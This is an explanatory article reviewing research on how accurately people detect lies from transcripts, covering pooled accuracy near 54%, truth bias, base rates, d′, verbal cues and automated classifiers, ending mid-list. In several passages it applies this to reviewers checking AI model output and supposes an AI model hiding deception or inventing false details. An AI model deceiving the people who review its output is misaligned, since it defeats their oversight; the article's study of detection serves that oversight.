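# How well people detect deception from transcripts, and whether their confidence tracks their accuracy

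## What does a lie-detection experiment measure?

In psychology, deception detection is the task of deciding whether another person's statement is honest or meant to mislead. Experiments on it go back at least to 1941. In most of them, participants judge from a short recording whether a stranger lied. In a smaller number, participants read a transcript instead, so they have little more than the words to go on. People who review the written output of AI models for signs of deception are in much the same position.

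Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents and found that people correctly tell lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is less settled whether people are more confident in the judgments they get right. Results on both questions depend heavily on what the experimenters had people do.

### How an experiment runs

In a lie-detection experiment, senders make statements, some honest and some deceptive, and judges see, hear or read them and decide which are which. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) describes the usual version, in which the senders are college students. The experimenter tells each sender whether to lie about their own attitudes or about something they have witnessed or taken part in, records the statement, and plays the recordings to the judges one at a time.

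After each statement, the judge decides whether it was honest or deceptive. The experimenter scores these verdicts against ground truth, which is what is known, independently of any judge, about whether the statement was deceptive. The National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009) compares this scoring to that of a true-false test. Some experiments also ask judges how confident they are, for instance as a percentage chance that the verdict is right. The experimenter can then check whether stated confidence matches the share of correct verdicts (calibration) and whether more confident verdicts are right more often (resolution).

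Bond and DePaulo's pool contains 384 samples of judges, totaling 24,483 people. In the typical sample, 41 judges each assessed one 52-second message from each of 16 senders. Judges in 277 samples only classified messages as lies or truths, judges in 92 rated honesty on a multi-point scale, and judges in 15 did both. In most samples (262), judges watched video with sound. Only 22 samples used a single medium other than video, audio or the two together, and this group would include transcripts. About 12% of the samples had any special incentive to catch lies.

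Bond and DePaulo also left out judges whom the experimenters had trained, who already knew the sender, or who had help from a polygraph or a systematic coding of the sender's behaviour. Their figure therefore describes people judging strangers on the spot and without aids. Someone who can spend hours studying a transcript is doing a somewhat different task.

Experimenters obtain lies in several ways. For *Why Don't People Lie More*, students at the University of California, San Diego, each recorded one true and one false account of a news event. The experimenters rewarded these senders for being convincing and judges for guessing correctly. Because each sender recorded both a truth and a lie, someone who always looks shifty does so in both videos. Other experimenters stage crimes. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an experiment in which participants committed one of four mock crimes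 and then denied it in a taped interview. Observers judged those tapes along with truthful denials from other suspects.

A laboratory led by the communication researcher Timothy Levine at Michigan State University let senders choose whether to lie. Participants played a very hard trivia game for cash with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. Partway through, the experimenter made an excuse to leave the room, with the answers in a folder within reach, and the partner suggested cheating. An interviewer later asked each participant whether any cheating had occurred, and the researchers knew the truth from the partner's report. About a third of the cheaters confessed. The others chose to lie, and had reason to fear real trouble if caught. The National Communication Association article lists three conditions the design was built to meet: the researchers know the truth for certain,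 people decide for themselves whether to lie, and it matters to them whether they are believed. According to the article, most experiments fall short of these conditions.

When participants choose freely, though, people who cheat and then deny it may differ from people who never cheated in ways unrelated to the denial. A judge who does well may therefore be picking up on the kind of person rather than on the statement. Random assignment removes that difference, but Bond and DePaulo point out that it also compels lies from people who are loath to tell them. This removes a clue that judges could use in ordinary life, where some people lie much more than others.

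### What counts as a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional philosophical definition, under which a person lies by making a statement to someone else that they believe to be false, intending the other person to believe it is true. Someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith has therefore not lied. The definition also doesn't require the statement to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that the man is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be there, but the prisoner still lied under this definition.

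Deception is broader than lying. It can involve true statements or no statement at all. The encyclopedia gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, so she has not lied, but she is trying to deceive her boyfriend about the date she had with Valentino the night before.

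Philosophers usually hold that a speaker has deceived someone only if that person comes to hold a false belief, a condition they don't place on lying. That definition doesn't suit an experiment, because the same statement would count as deceptive for the judges it fooled but not for the judges who saw through it. The psychologist Aldert Vrij's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, avoids this problem by including unsuccessful attempts. Levine (2014) also focuses on the sender, defining deception as intentionally, knowingly or purposely misleading another person. For scoring verdicts, a statement therefore counts as deceptive if the sender made it in order to mislead, whether or not it worked.

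Judges in these experiments are therefore assessing what the sender believed and intended, rather than checking facts. The experimenter knows this ground truth only because they arranged the situation. There is usually no such simple way to establish it for an AI model.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Judges with the same overall accuracy could behave very differently in a police station or an audit. If half the statements in a set are lies, a judge who calls every statement honest gets all the truths right and all the lies wrong, and scores 50%. A judge who calls every statement deceptive also scores 50%, and one who tosses a coin scores about 50%. Readers can see the difference between these judges only if a study reports accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies separately.

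Most judges show some truth bias, the tendency to call statements honest more often than deceptive, regardless of which they are. Levine computes it as the number of messages judged honest divided by the number of messages judged, and reports that in his own research the ratio always exceeds one half. Senders contribute to the bias because they try to look honest and to some extent succeed. Bond and DePaulo suspect that laboratories understate the bias, because people in daily life accept much of what they hear without considering whether it is true, whereas participants in an experiment have to judge every statement.

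In samples where judges caught more lies, they tended to recognize fewer truths. The correlation was −0.53 across the 207 samples for which Bond and DePaulo could calculate both accuracies. They conclude that studies differ mostly in how suspicious the judges were and only a little in how well the judges could tell lies from truths. A researcher who reported only the share of lies caught could therefore mistake suspicious judges for skilled ones.

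Then there is the base rate, the share of the judged statements that are in fact deceptive. In 343 of Bond and DePaulo's 384 samples it was exactly 50%. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of their data, calls the even split "ubiquitous" and examines its implications. They are easy to work out for an imaginary judge who is right about 80% of truths and 40% of lies:

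- With half the statements deceptive, the judge scores 60%.
- With one statement in ten deceptive, the same judge scores 76%.
- With nine in ten deceptive, the score falls to 44%.

Nothing about the judge has changed. A score of 76% is unimpressive when one statement in ten is a lie, because calling every statement honest would score 90%.

The base rate matters even more to anyone who has to act on a verdict. Suppose our judge reads 100 statements, 50 of them deceptive, and calls 30 deceptive. Of those 30 verdicts, 20 are correct, or two in three. If only 10 of the 100 statements are deceptive and the judge detects lies and doubts truths at the same rates, the judge calls 22 deceptive, and only 4 of those verdicts are correct. Bond and DePaulo call the share of "deceptive" verdicts, or of "honest" verdicts, that are correct "response accuracy". They calculated it only for samples with equal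 numbers of lies and truths, because it depends so strongly on the mix.

### Separating discrimination from suspicion

Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell lies from truths from the judge's tendency to favor one answer. Psychologists first applied it in studies of perception, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection among its applications. Under the theory, each statement gives the judge an impression of how suspicious it seems. Lies and truths each produce a range of impressions, and the two ranges overlap. The judge sets a threshold and says "deceptive" whenever the impression exceeds it.

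The verdicts depend on two separate quantities, d′ and the threshold. The first, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is how far apart lies and truths are, on average, in the judge's impression, measured in standard deviations of the impressions. A d′ of zero means that lies and truths look alike to the judge. With a lower threshold, the judge catches more lies but also accuses more honest people.

To calculate d′ one needs only two rates: H, the share of lies the judge calls deceptive, and F, the share of truths the judge calls deceptive. A University of Birmingham handout gives the formulas:

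d′ = z(H) − z(F)

share correct on a balanced set = 0.5 + (H − F)/2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The imaginary judge from above calls 40% of lies and 20% of truths deceptive. That gives z(40%) − z(20%) = −0.25 + 0.84 = 0.59. The table shows what happens when d′ stays at 0.59 and only the threshold moves. (The threshold is in standard deviations above the average impression that a truth makes.)

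| Judge | Threshold | Lies called deceptive | Truths called deceptive | Correct on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very trusting | 2.00 | 8% | 2% | 53% |
| Trusting | 0.84 | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Neutral | 0.29 | 62% | 38% | 62% |
| Suspicious | −0.25 | 80% | 60% | 60% |

A suspicious judge can catch twice as many lies as a trusting one without being any better at telling lies from truths. *He's guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002) found a similar pattern in real data. Training and experience did not improve people's ability to tell lies from truths, but made them more likely to answer "deceptive".

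A d′ of 0.59 means that a randomly chosen lie would seem more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth about 66% of the time.

Plain percentage correct works fairly well in the standard experiment. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ for their 207 samples, expecting to learn something new, but it correlated with percentage correct at 0.988. This is probably because, as the table illustrates, moderate shifts in the threshold barely change the overall score on a balanced set, and only extreme shifts pull it towards 50%. Percentage correct can be more misleading with unbalanced sets or very trusting judges.

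d′ is independent of the judge's threshold only if impressions of lies and of truths both follow a normal curve with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov note that researchers cannot check this from yes-or-no verdicts. Graded answers do allow the check, because each step from "certainly honest" to "certainly deceptive" serves as a separate threshold, and this is another reason to collect confidence ratings. The formula is also undefined for a judge who calls everything honest, because z(0%) is minus infinity. Finally, d′ is easy to confuse with the d that Bond and DePaulo also report, which is on a different scale. In most of their calculations, d is the gap between truths and lies divided by how much judges differ from one another.

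### What is left in a transcript

A transcript records what was said, but the transcriber may either keep hesitations, false starts and repetitions or remove them without saying so. The voice, the face and the timing are lost, including how long the sender paused before answering, unless someone wrote it down. However, Bond and DePaulo argue that the popular stereotype of a liar, fidgeting and avoiding eye contact, is largely visual, and that access to what a person says allows more thoughtful judgement. A reader can also go back and compare one answer with another. When an AI model communicates only in text, there is no face or voice for the transcript to leave out.

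The videos and transcripts used in experiments contain little of what exposes lies in ordinary life. According to research cited by Bond and DePaulo, people who are asked how they discovered a particular lie rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They mention physical evidence or a third party, and the discovery often took days, weeks or months. Experimenters deliberately withhold such evidence from the judge, along with most information about what the sender stood to gain. The experiments therefore measure how well people can detect a lie from the statement alone, which is much narrower than how well they discover lies in ordinary life.

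How often are judges right when they have little besides the words to go on? And are the verdicts they give with more confidence correct more often?

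## How often are people right when they judge from a transcript?

People who read a transcript do about as well at spotting lies as people who watch video with sound, and neither group does much better than guessing. In three recent experiments, ordinary readers judged 49%, 54% and 55% of transcripts correctly. Each set had about as many lies as truths, so guessing would score about 50%. The same level of skill is much less useful where lies are rare.

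### The pooled figure

The 54% that Bond and DePaulo reported is an average over 292 samples of judges who sorted messages into lies and truths. Half of the samples scored between 50% and 58%. Fewer than one in seven scored above 60%, and the extremes were 31% and 73%. When Bond and DePaulo weighted the samples by precision, the average was 53.46%, with a 95% confidence interval of 53.31% to 53.59%. Accuracy was about 57% in earlier, smaller reviews.

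The pooled result is better than chance by only about four correct verdicts in every hundred, though with this many judges the difference is very unlikely to be luck. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes laypeople as no better than chance.

The average also doesn't show that judges did better on truths than on lies. In the 207 samples where the two could be counted separately, judges recognized 61.34% of truths and caught 47.55% of lies. They called about 57% of all messages honest, so they caught slightly fewer lies than a coin toss would have. The mean d′ was 0.24, which means that a randomly chosen lie seems more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth about 57% of the time.

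Results differ between experiments partly because each one tests a limited number of judges. Bond and DePaulo estimate that this accounts for 45% of the variance between samples. Without it, average accuracy has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points across experiments. If those averages follow a normal curve, about 95% of experiments have a true average between 45% and 63%. Some set-ups could therefore be noticeably easier than others, but one in which unaided strangers are right 80% of the time is unlikely. In the sample with the most verdicts, 161 judges made 64 each and were right 54.30% of the time.

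Senders' preparation and motivation affect judges' accuracy only slightly. Senders who had time to prepare were slightly harder to catch (d = −0.14, from 24 comparisons). In experiments that varied motivation directly, motivated senders were slightly easier to catch (d = 0.17, from 42 comparisons). Across the whole pool, though, judges scored 53.9% with motivated senders and 53.4% with unmotivated ones, and the difference was not significant.

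Bond and DePaulo nevertheless object to the conclusion that people are bad at detecting deception. Relative to how much judges differ from one another, people's ability to tell lies from truths has a mean d of about 0.4, which is larger than roughly 60% of the effects in a compilation covering 474 topics in social psychology. Judges called 61% of truths and 52% of lies honest. That nine-point gap can be a respectable effect if judges' scores don't vary much, but it is still small for someone who has to act on the verdict.

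### Reading compared with watching

Most judges in the pool watched video with sound, so 54% is not really a figure for transcripts. For a direct comparison, Bond and DePaulo turned to 50 studies that had varied the medium, which gave them 177 pairwise comparisons. Silent video was clearly the worst:

- It trailed video with sound by 0.44 standard deviations (58 comparisons).
- It trailed audio by 0.37 (34 comparisons).
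- It trailed transcripts by 0.28 (10 comparisons).

Across the whole pool, judges of silent video averaged 50.5%, about the same as guessing. Judges of audio averaged 53.0%, and judges of video with sound averaged 54.0%. Going by those averages, judges did better with transcripts than with silent video by very roughly two percentage points.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between transcripts and either audio or video with sound. This is weak evidence that accuracy is equal, because at most 28 of the 177 comparisons can have involved transcripts and either of these formats, and a small difference could easily go undetected in so few. The evidence on audio versus video with sound is stronger. Across 47 comparisons, seeing the speaker as well as hearing them improved accuracy by only 0.06 standard deviations.

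Later experimenters often expected reading to help, because a reader cannot be distracted by fidgeting or a nervous face. Evanoff, Porter and Black (2014), in *Video killed the radio star?*, tested this with lies told for far higher stakes than those in most laboratory studies. They collected 20 televised pleas by people whose relatives had gone missing. Ten were sincere, and the other ten came from people who had killed the missing person, according to overwhelming evidence. The researchers randomly assigned 231 Canadian undergraduates to read all 20 pleas, hear them, watch them with sound or watch them without sound. The clips lasted 17 seconds on average, so the transcripts probably averaged around 50 words.

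Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, used longer and less dramatic material. Fourteen people each gave one true and one invented account of a bad experience, such as an accident or a crime. The accounts averaged about 250 words. The fourteen were all acquaintances of the research assistants, who could therefore check which account was true. Each of 246 judges read, heard or watched eight accounts, four true and four invented, each from a different person.

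| Experiment | Medium | Truths right | Lies right | Overall | Called honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evanoff and colleagues | Transcript | 63.4% | 44.8% | 54.1% | 59% |
| Evanoff and colleagues | Audio | 52.8% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50% |
| Evanoff and colleagues | Silent video | 52.9% | 50.8% | 52.0% | 51% |
| Evanoff and colleagues | Video with sound | 51.6% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 50% |
| Bogaard and colleagues | Transcript | 58.8% | 39.5% | 49.1% | 60% |
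| Bogaard and colleagues | Audio | 60.7% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 61% |
| Bogaard and colleagues | Video with sound | 58.2% | 36.6% | 47.4% | 61% |

(For Bogaard and colleagues, the last two columns follow from the two before them.)

Neither team found a significant effect of medium on overall accuracy. Both had predicted that judges who saw video with sound would do worse than readers, and those judges did score lowest in both experiments, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Other researchers have reported almost every possible order. Evanoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which transcripts gave the worst results, and Bogaard and colleagues cite one in which video with sound did.

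The readers in the experiment by Bogaard and colleagues showed no sign of being able to tell lies from truths. On a credibility scale from 1 to 10, they rated true accounts 6.02 on average and invented ones 6.03. The task may have been harder than usual. Every sender told both a truth and a lie, so judging a sender's character didn't help, whereas the pleaders on television were either innocent or murderers. The judges had also just gone through a list of 17 verbal cues to deception, which may have steered their attention. And if the three groups were about equal in size, the readers gave only about 650 verdicts in total. The margin of error is then about four percentage points either way, so their 49% accuracy is compatible with a true figure slightly above chance.

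The evidence on whether reading makes people more trusting is mixed. Evanoff and colleagues found that readers called more pleas honest than any other group did. Bogaard and colleagues found no difference. Bond and DePaulo found that messages seemed less truthful in transcripts than in video with sound (d = −0.32), but they had only five comparisons.

The readers of the pleas may have been the normal group and the other three unusual. The readers called 59% of statements honest, close to the average in the pool, while the groups who saw or heard the pleas showed no truth bias. In the pool, judges of silent video called 54% of unmotivated senders truthful but only 47% of motivated ones, and few senders have more reason to want to be believed than someone suspected of killing a relative. An innocent person in that position may look like a liar because of distress, most of which a transcript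 hides. This explanation is incomplete, because judges who only heard the pleas also showed no truth bias, and Bond and DePaulo found that motivation made no difference to how honest senders sounded.

Evanoff and colleagues also asked how each plea made the judges feel. Readers reported more sadness after honest pleas than after deceptive ones, even though they could barely tell the two apart when giving verdicts. The researchers interpret such reactions as a sign that people unconsciously pick up on cues they don't use in their verdicts. But averaged over all four groups, none of the seven emotions measured differed between honest and deceptive pleas, so the evidence for unconscious detection is weak.

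Loconte, Battaglini and Pietrini (2025), in *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues*, used transcripts of 62 videotaped interviews, 32 genuine and 30 deceptive. Lay judges were right 54.7% of the time and expert judges 59.4%. Calling every interview genuine would have been right 51.6% of the time, about three points below the lay judges. The experts' lead of nearly five points over the lay judges was measured on only this one set of interviews.

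All of these transcripts record speech, so the experiments can't settle how well readers detect lies composed in writing. Unlike a speaker, a person who writes a fake review or a misleading email can revise it before anyone reads it. Since preparation made spoken lies slightly harder to detect, there is no obvious reason to expect readers to do better with written ones.

### When lies are rare

Because judges call most statements honest, they are right more often about truths than about lies. Psychologists call this the veracity effect, and it is one of the main subjects of *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*. Levine lists the effect among the implications of truth bias, together with the Park–Levine probability model, which relates overall accuracy to the base rate:

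overall accuracy = (base rate × share of lies caught) + ((1 − base rate) × share of truths recognized)

At Bond and DePaulo's pooled rates, accuracy would rise from 54% when half the statements are lies to 61% when one in twenty is a lie. The readers in Bogaard and colleagues' experiment, who could not tell lies from truths, would score 58% when one in twenty is a lie.

The higher score is no help to someone searching for deception. Suppose a team reads 1,000 transcripts, of which 50 are deceptive, and performs exactly at the pooled rates:

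| | Flagged as deceptive | Passed as honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| Honest | 367 | 583 | 950 |
| Total | 391 | 609 | 1,000 |

Only 24 of the 391 flags are right, or about 6%, compared with 56% of "deceptive" verdicts in the pool's balanced experiments. The team also misses more than half of the deceptive transcripts. The probability that a transcript is deceptive is 5% before the team judges it, about 6% if the team flags it, and 4.3% if the team passes it as honest. If the team had picked 391 transcripts at random, it would have found about 20 of the 50 deceptive ones, about four fewer than it found by reading them.

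The example assumes that judges catch the same share of lies, and doubt the same share of truths, however rare lies are. That may well be wrong. Someone who knows that most transcripts are honest would probably flag fewer of them, and someone whose job is to find deception might flag more. Direct evidence is scarce, but one can check how much a change of this kind would matter by holding d′ at the pooled average of 0.24 and moving only the threshold:

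- A cautious team that wrongly flags 10% of honest transcripts would catch about 15% of deceptive ones. Its flags would be right 7% of the time.
- A very cautious team that wrongly flags 1% of honest transcripts would flag only about ten in total, and one of them would be right.
- A suspicious team that wrongly flags 60% of honest transcripts would catch 69% of deceptive ones, and its flags would be right slightly less than 6% of the time.

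So the threshold hardly affects the conclusion, and somewhat greater skill wouldn't change it. If the expert judges of interview transcripts were right 59.4% of the time on both lies and truths, 7% of their flags would be right in this example. For half of its flags to be right, a team that caught half of the deceptive transcripts could wrongly flag only 25 of the 950 honest ones. That would require a d′ of about 1.9, eight times the pooled average.

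Judges might also become better or worse at distinguishing lies from truths when lies are rare, for instance because their attention slips. The deceptive transcripts in a real collection might be more blatant than laboratory lies, or better disguised. Any of these would change d′, but we can't tell by how much from experiments with equal numbers of lies and truths.

### Do some judges do much better than others?

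A few excellent judges among many who are guessing could in principle produce an average of 54%. If that is the case, an organisation could test its readers and rely on the best ones.

High scores are poor evidence of unusual skill, because experiments are short. Suppose 41 judges each assess 16 messages, as in the typical sample, and each judge has a 54% chance of being right about any message. At least one of them will probably get 13 or more right, a score of over 80%. That judge would still have only a 54% chance of being right about each message in the next test.

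In 2008, Bond and DePaulo published a second analysis, using a statistical method to separate real differences between judges from this kind of luck. They concluded that judges differ very little in ability. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, this challenged the view of the psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman that a small number of people with long experience of certain kinds of lies can detect them very accurately. O'Sullivan and Ekman had found, for instance, that a minority of psychotherapists quickly notice lies about feelings, and that insightful police officers notice lies about crimes. O'Sullivan replied that individuals do differ significantly "if you pick your subjects appropriately". The two sides are partly talking about different people, since a large pool made up mostly of students could show almost no variation in ability even if rare experts exist. But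 someone claiming to have found such an expert would need to show that the person still scores well on new statements.

*The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009) reports how consistently ordinary students detected lies in videos across two sessions a week apart. When the videos showed children answering yes-or-no questions about something they had done wrong, the students' performance was highly reliable from one session to the next. When the videos showed adults giving true or invented accounts, which are closer to most transcripts, performance in the two sessions was not significantly correlated.

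Bond and DePaulo's second analysis also found that senders differ far more than judges do. Some people seem honest even when they lie, and others seem dishonest even when they tell the truth, so whether a lie succeeds depends more on who tells it than on who judges it. The choice of senders can therefore affect an experiment's result. Bogaard and colleagues followed a recommendation by Levine and planned for about 500 verdicts in each medium, but those verdicts all concerned the same 14 people. With another 14 senders, the 49% might have been several points higher or lower.

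Familiarity with a sender helps a little. In 21 comparisons in the 2006 pool, judges were right 55.9% of the time when they had already seen the sender and 52.3% when they had not. Across the pool, judges were also slightly more inclined to believe senders they had seen before. Someone who reviews one AI model's output is judging the same sender repeatedly. By analogy, how well that model hides its deception could matter more than who reads the transcripts, though these experiments involved only human senders.

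## Why is accuracy so low, and how much does the text give away?

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people detect lies so poorly. One is that judges rely on the wrong cues. (A cue is any feature of a statement, or of the sender's behaviour, that may differ between lies and truths.) The other is that the cues are too weak, so even a judge who used the right ones would often be wrong. Teaching judges better cues should help a lot if they are using the wrong ones, but if the cues are weak, it won't help much and judges need better evidence instead.

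Research mostly supports the weak-cue explanation. Even trained coders and software, working carefully from the text, are right only about 65% to 75% of the time.

### Wrong cues or weak cues?

People hold wrong beliefs about liars. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief in 51 of them was that lying is linked to gaze, but liars make about as much eye contact as people who are telling the truth. People also may not know what sways their judgments. Hartwig and Bond's *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* examines which cues went along with "deceptive" verdicts, rather than what judges said they looked for.

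They used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people infer something hidden from signs they can observe, as a doctor infers an illness from symptoms. Applied to lying, the model has three links. Each is measured as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

1. From deception to cue: liars give somewhat fewer details than truth tellers (−0.20).
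2. From cue to verdict: judges tend to think a statement deceptive when it has few details (−0.37).
3. From verdict to deception: judges' impressions of deceptiveness correlate with actual deception at about 0.21.

Judges can be accurate only if they react to cues that really do go with lying. When there are many cues, and under an assumption discussed below, accuracy is a product:

accuracy = (how well the cues predict deception) × (how well the same cues predict verdicts) × (how closely the two sets of predictions match)

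Accuracy could be low because judges rely on the wrong cues, or because the cues are only weakly related to deception. If the cues are weak, even judges who rely on the right ones can't detect deception accurately.

Hartwig and Bond estimated these quantities in four meta-analyses. In the first, they used data on 153 groups of senders and 66 cues to find what judges react to. Judges were most suspicious of senders who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). Eye contact was more weakly correlated with suspicion (−0.15) than most other cues.

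They then compared judges' reactions with the behaviour of real liars. Across 57 cues, judges tended to react more to cues that were more strongly linked to lying (a correlation of 0.59). The correlation was 0.72 in the 25 groups of senders for which researchers had measured both reactions and behaviour, though it varied widely between groups. Judges' main mistake was to give cues too much weight. The average cue had a correlation of 0.25 with verdicts but only 0.09 with lying. Judges did not mistake a real sign of honesty for a sign of deception, or the reverse, for any of the 57 cues.

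The fourth meta-analysis covered studies that had combined several cues, and it gave the figures for the formula:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The cues judges rely on already match the cues that predict lying so closely that a perfect match would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. If judges also used the cues with perfect consistency, accuracy would reach 0.36, the most that these cues allow. Lies are unusually hard to predict from the available cues. In 249 studies of other kinds of judgement, the cues predicted the right answer with an average correlation of 0.80.

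The wrong-cue explanation isn't entirely ruled out, however. Hartwig and Bond calculated the match of 0.93, rather than measuring it directly, by dividing 0.21 by the other two figures. This assumes that judges pick up nothing useful beyond the cues that researchers coded. If judges pick up as much beyond those cues as people do in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86.

The lens model also makes individual judges look more accurate than they are. At the pooled rates in the previous section, a single verdict correlates with the truth at only about 0.09. The model mostly deals with how deceptive a sender seems to a group, and averaging over a group removes much of its members' inconsistency, so a person judging alone probably has more room for improvement than the formula implies.

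### Which verbal cues differ

*Cues to deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003) is a meta-analysis of 1,338 estimates covering 158 cues. Liars were less forthcoming than truth tellers and told less compelling stories, with fewer ordinary imperfections and unusual details. They also seemed more tense and made a worse impression. Many behaviours had little or no link to lying. According to *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the median effect size among 88 of the cues was d = 0.10, which means that the distributions for liars and truth tellers overlap by 96%.

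A transcript omits most signs of tension but includes the story. The table gives Hartwig and Bond's correlations for some cues a reader could notice, with eye contact for comparison. A negative correlation means that liars, or senders whom judges thought deceptive, showed less of the cue.

| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with seeming deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory information | −0.24 | −0.35 |
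| Details | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Seems inconsistent or ambivalent | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Logical structure | −0.16 | −0.34 |
| Plausibility | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Negative statements | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Length of response | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Eye contact | 0.00 | −0.15 |

Judges rely heavily on plausibility, but it is a poor guide because liars can choose a dull story that nobody would question, and true stories are sometimes strange. Among the verbal cues with a noticeable effect, detail has the strongest support because its figure comes from 24 groups of senders. The figure for sensory information is slightly higher but comes from only four groups.

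### What trained coders achieve

Two well-known methods turn cues of this kind into a score. Criteria-Based Content Analysis grew out of German psychologists' work on children's testimony in sexual abuse cases. A trained coder scores the transcript on 19 criteria, usually giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Some criteria concern the whole account, such as its logical structure and amount of detail. Others concern specific features, such as whether the speaker reproduces a conversation, mentions an unexpected complication, or admits to having forgotten something. A higher total counts as evidence of honesty, because people who invent a story either seldom think of such features or omit them for fear of seeming unsure. There is no standard passing score.

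Reality Monitoring comes from memory research. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds, places, times and feelings, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more reasoning ("I must have been tired, because..."). The coder counts or rates both kinds of content. With either method, a one-line denial gives the coder very little to score, even if it is true.

These methods are about 70% accurate, according to Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*. They also warn that researchers have often tested such methods on few statements, and on the same ones they used to set the scoring rule. That inflates measured accuracy, because a rule can fit the quirks of those statements and then fail on new ones.

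Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, allowed for this problem. They pooled 144 groups of senders for which researchers had predicted deception from at least two cues, and estimated that formulas combining these cues would correctly classify about 68% of new statements. The cues weren't all verbal, but speech content and written features made up more than 60% of them on average, and the mix of cues made no significant difference to how well deception could be predicted. Highly motivated lies, most of them told to cover up a crime, were about as predictable as lies told with no special motivation. This is somewhat at odds with *Cues to deception*, which reported stronger cues in senders who were motivated to succeed.

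So the text contains more information about deception than most judges use. But a coder with a formula has an advantage over an ordinary judge, because someone has already fitted the formula to many similar statements known to be true or false.

### Judging by detail alone

Verschuere and colleagues tried a much simpler method, asking people only how detailed a statement was rather than whether it was deceptive. In nine studies, they tested whether this "use-the-best" rule works better than letting people use any cue they like or telling them to use several.

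The first three studies used written alibis in Dutch. Some senders truthfully described how they had spent the previous quarter of an hour on campus. The others had just carried out a mock theft of an exam and made up an innocent account. In Studies 2 and 3, which had 338 participants in total, people who judged honesty directly gave true and false alibis nearly the same ratings. People who judged how detailed the alibis were, or how easily someone could verify them, rated the true ones clearly higher. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each alibi and applied a cut-off from one study to the other. They classified 65% to 67% of alibis correctly using detail ratings, 69% to 70% using verifiability ratings, and 50% to 52% using direct honesty ratings. A single reader would probably do worse, because these figures are based on ratings averaged across readers.

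Study 4 had the same result with German interview transcripts, and Study 5 showed that people could still use the rule when they knew the aim was to catch liars. In Study 6, four interviewers questioned 44 people and believed anyone whose account they rated at least 6 out of 10 for detail. They were right 79% of the time, but with so few people the true figure could easily be 65% or 90%. In Study 7, the researchers replaced detail with gaze aversion, and the difference between lies and truths almost disappeared.

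Studies 8 and 9 tested whether people detect deception better with one cue than with four. One group rated only detail before giving a verdict. The other also rated the sender's emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting. In Study 8, the single-cue group was more accurate (58.9% against 54.3%), though the researchers called the evidence for their hypothesis "anecdotal". In Study 9, they gave the single-cue group an explicit rule for turning the rating into a verdict, and the gap was larger (66.4% against 59.1%).

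Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated these last two studies with 549 new participants:

| | Detail only | Detail only, with an explicit rule | Four cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 8 | 58.9% | | 54.3% |
| Study 9 | | 66.4% | 59.1% |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk | 62.4% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

They concluded that Study 9 replicated and Study 8 did not, but even the Study 9 replication was weak. The explicit rule's advantage over four cues shrank from seven points to three, and the new data were only 1.23 times as likely if there was a real difference as if there was none. Without the rule, people who used only detail did slightly worse than people who used four cues.

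The claim that less information is better therefore looks doubtful. More likely, people benefit from rating detail at all and from having a fixed rule for using the rating. In the replication, every group was right more than 60% of the time. But Zickfeld and Elbæk had no group that judged without guidance, so the evidence that rating detail beats intuition comes from the original studies.

Verschuere and colleagues also point out where the rule might fail. Their senders described recent events, the honest ones were willing and able to give specifics, and the liars were following instructions. A liar with more at stake might invent details. The rule also makes little sense for an opinion or a promise, where an honest person has no memory to draw on. An AI model can presumably produce details for a false account as easily as for a true one, so it would be risky to rely on the rule for AI transcripts.

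### What software achieves

Software can weigh hundreds of features of a text consistently and without fatigue. Researchers usually collect statements known to be truthful or deceptive, convert the text into numbers, train a model to tell the two kinds apart, and test it on other statements. The simplest models count words or types of words. More recent ones use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage.

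Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of this work and pooled 3,653 models from 97 datasets. Average accuracy, adjusted to a balanced set, was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). When nine in ten statements were in the same category, predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% a model would get by always choosing that category.

More sophisticated models barely helped:

- Embeddings were 1.5 percentage points more accurate than simple linguistic counts.
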